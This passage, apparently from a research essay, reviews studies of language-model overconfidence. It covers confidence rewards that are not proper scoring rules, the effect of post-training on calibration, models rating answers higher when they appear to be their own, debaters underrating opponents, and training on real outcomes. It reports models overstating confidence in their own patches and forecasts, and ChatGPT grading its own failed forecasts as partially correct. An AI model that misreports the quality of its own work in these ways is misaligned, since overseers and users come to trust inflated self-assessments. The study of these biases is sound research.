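bonus = 2 × (*r* − *a*) × (*s* − 0.5),

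where *r* is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, *a* is the recent average reward and *s* is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above average, stating 90% adds 0.8. If it scores one point below, stating 90% costs 0.8. This also improved calibration, but it isn't a proper scoring rule. The bonus changes in a straight line with *s*, so a model that expects its answer to be even slightly better than average does best by claiming 100%.

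More recent work suggests that the choice of reward also contributes to overconfidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a small Qwen model was overconfident after training that rewarded only correct answers, but well calibrated after training with a reward based on the Brier score. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites a similar finding by Xie and colleagues (2026) that models trained to imitate examples tend to be calibrated, while those trained to maximise a reward tend to become overconfident.

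Training after the initial stage doesn't explain all of the error in stated percentages. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models with their *base* versions, which had learned only to continue text. One measure of confidence was the probability a model assigned to each answer of a multiple-choice question. By that measure, the average calibration error was 6 points for the base versions, 19 for the models with later training, and 22 when those models used their usual chat format.

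When the researchers instead asked for a percentage, the average error was already 39 points for the base versions, compared with 61 for the trained ones in chat format. Base models may copy the confident numbers people write, or they may not follow the request well enough to give a meaningful number. No one appears to have directly tested how this training affects win forecasts by comparing a model's forecasts before and after it.

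### Confidence in its own words

In their main experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model rates an answer as more likely to be correct when the answer appears to be its own. They showed each model a question and an answer, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. The answer appeared either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message. On average, the models gave probabilities 18 percentage points higher for answers that appeared to be their own. The difference ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama model to 35 for the larger Qwen model. In a separate test of GPT-5.2, the difference was 11 points.

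The researchers asked for the model's confidence in each of the four options for every question, which extends the zero-sum test to four sides. Exactly one option is correct, so the four probabilities should add up to 100%. The average total was 198% to 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own and 135% to 243% when they came from the user, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. Attributing the answers to the user therefore removed only part of the excess.

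Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model assumes it wouldn't have given an answer without good reason. That assumption is sensible in an ordinary conversation, where the model did choose the answer, but it was false for most of the options in this experiment because the researchers had inserted them. The difference also appeared on open-ended mathematics problems, where the answers were the model's own, but it was smaller, at about 10 points when the models gave percentages.

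A similar bias could inflate win forecasts in a debate. A model's own speeches appear in the conversation as its replies, while its opponent's speeches come from outside. If the model rates its own text as more reliable, it will overrate its case from the start, and the bias may grow as it writes more. When two copies of a model debate each other, this bias could lead both to forecast a win. Researchers could check this by giving a model the full transcript of its debate in a user message and asking which side will win.

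The programming results show that overconfidence doesn't depend on this bias. Kaddour and colleagues included the finished patch in the reviewers' instructions and presented it as another agent's work, but the reviewers' estimates were still far too high. They also had GPT and Gemini review each other's patches, with 25 patches in each comparison. GPT's estimates averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's averaged 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's.

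Over all 100 tasks, 35% of GPT's patches worked, compared with 22% of Gemini's, which would justify 13 points of either difference. GPT may have favoured its own work beyond that, but Gemini clearly didn't. If the 25 patches were typical, even GPT's estimate for Gemini's patches was about 29 points too high.

### Underrating the opponent

When Prasad and Nguyen had models debate copies of themselves, the prompt described the opponent as "without question another copy of yourself" and equally competent. This implies a 50% chance of winning, but the opening forecasts averaged 64%. They fell to 50% only when the prompt also stated that figure. This suggests that the models had the information they needed but didn't use it.

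However, the paper's appendix also shows the sentence about a 50% chance in the prompt for the debates with public bets, where opening forecasts averaged 63.5%. Either the appendix doesn't show the prompt the researchers used, or the sentence had a large effect in one set of debates and almost none in the other. If the second explanation is right, it is much less certain that stating the chance corrects the forecast.

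Two sensible players can also underrate each other because each knows less about its opponent than about itself. According to Xu and colleagues, Moore and Healy used this idea to explain how people compare themselves with others. On easy tasks, people underestimate their own performance but underestimate other people's even more, so they think they did better than others. On hard tasks, they overestimate their own performance but overestimate other people's even more, so they think they did worse.

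Suppose two debaters expect an average speech to deserve 50 points out of 100, and both write one that deserves 80. Each examines its own speech and estimates 75 points, but guesses 60 for the other speech, which it hasn't seen. Both therefore expect to win. If language models find it easy to write a persuasive speech, this could explain some of why their opening forecasts average more than 50%. By the same reasoning, forecasts should average less than 50% in a contest where both sides expect to perform badly, but none of the debates tested this.

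Xu and colleagues asked models to answer questions in the role of an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The roles hardly changed accuracy, but GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B stated lower confidence when answering as a randomly chosen person than as themselves. A model that knows nothing about its opponent may imagine a randomly chosen person and expect to win.

### Training on real results

People usually remember some of their past wins and losses. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) points out that a language model generally starts a task with no such history, and reports that models know little about their own correctness that another model couldn't predict. The lack of history can explain why forecasts are inaccurate, but not why they are too high, because a player without a record could just as easily underrate itself. It may instead leave some other bias uncorrected.

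Showing a model its results only partly corrects its optimism. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the models' average forecasts were still above 50% after eight contracts. A model that keeps its own record may also grade itself generously. After the World Cup matches, Ding and colleagues gave the models the scores and asked them to assess their forecasts. Gemini called its forecast incorrect 86% of the time when the outcome it had rated most likely didn't happen. ChatGPT did so only 36% of the time and called another 55% of such forecasts partially correct.

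Training can instead teach a model from its own results. Hathidara trained a small Qwen model on household tasks in the text game ALFWorld. The model attempted each task six times and stated its chance of eventual success at every step. The training rewarded success and forecasts with good Brier scores, and it included a term to keep the forecasts from collapsing to one value or to the ends of the scale.

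Across four versions of the reward, the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the Brier score fell from 0.25 to between 0.04 and 0.05. A version that rewarded only the correct format improved neither measure. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 5.7% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. That share was low because failed attempts were more common and usually lasted longer.

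Most of this improvement came from learning how rarely the model succeeds. Always predicting 5.7% would give a Brier score of 0.054, about the same as the worst trained version and 0.01 worse than the best. In the first three steps, where 20% of steps belonged to successful attempts, a constant forecast would score 0.161, compared with 0.137 to 0.157 for the trained versions.

The trained models also became better at recognising which tasks they would fail. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The models did not become better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, except during the first few steps of a second text game, TextWorld.

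The same method could be applied to contests, but a model that learned only its overall win rate would make poor forecasts against new opponents. After training against a weak chess engine that it beat 80% of the time, it might also forecast 80% against a strong one. Self-play would teach it to forecast 50%, which is correct on average against a copy of itself but not against stronger or weaker opponents. The training would need opponents of varied strength and some information the model could use to judge how strong each one was.
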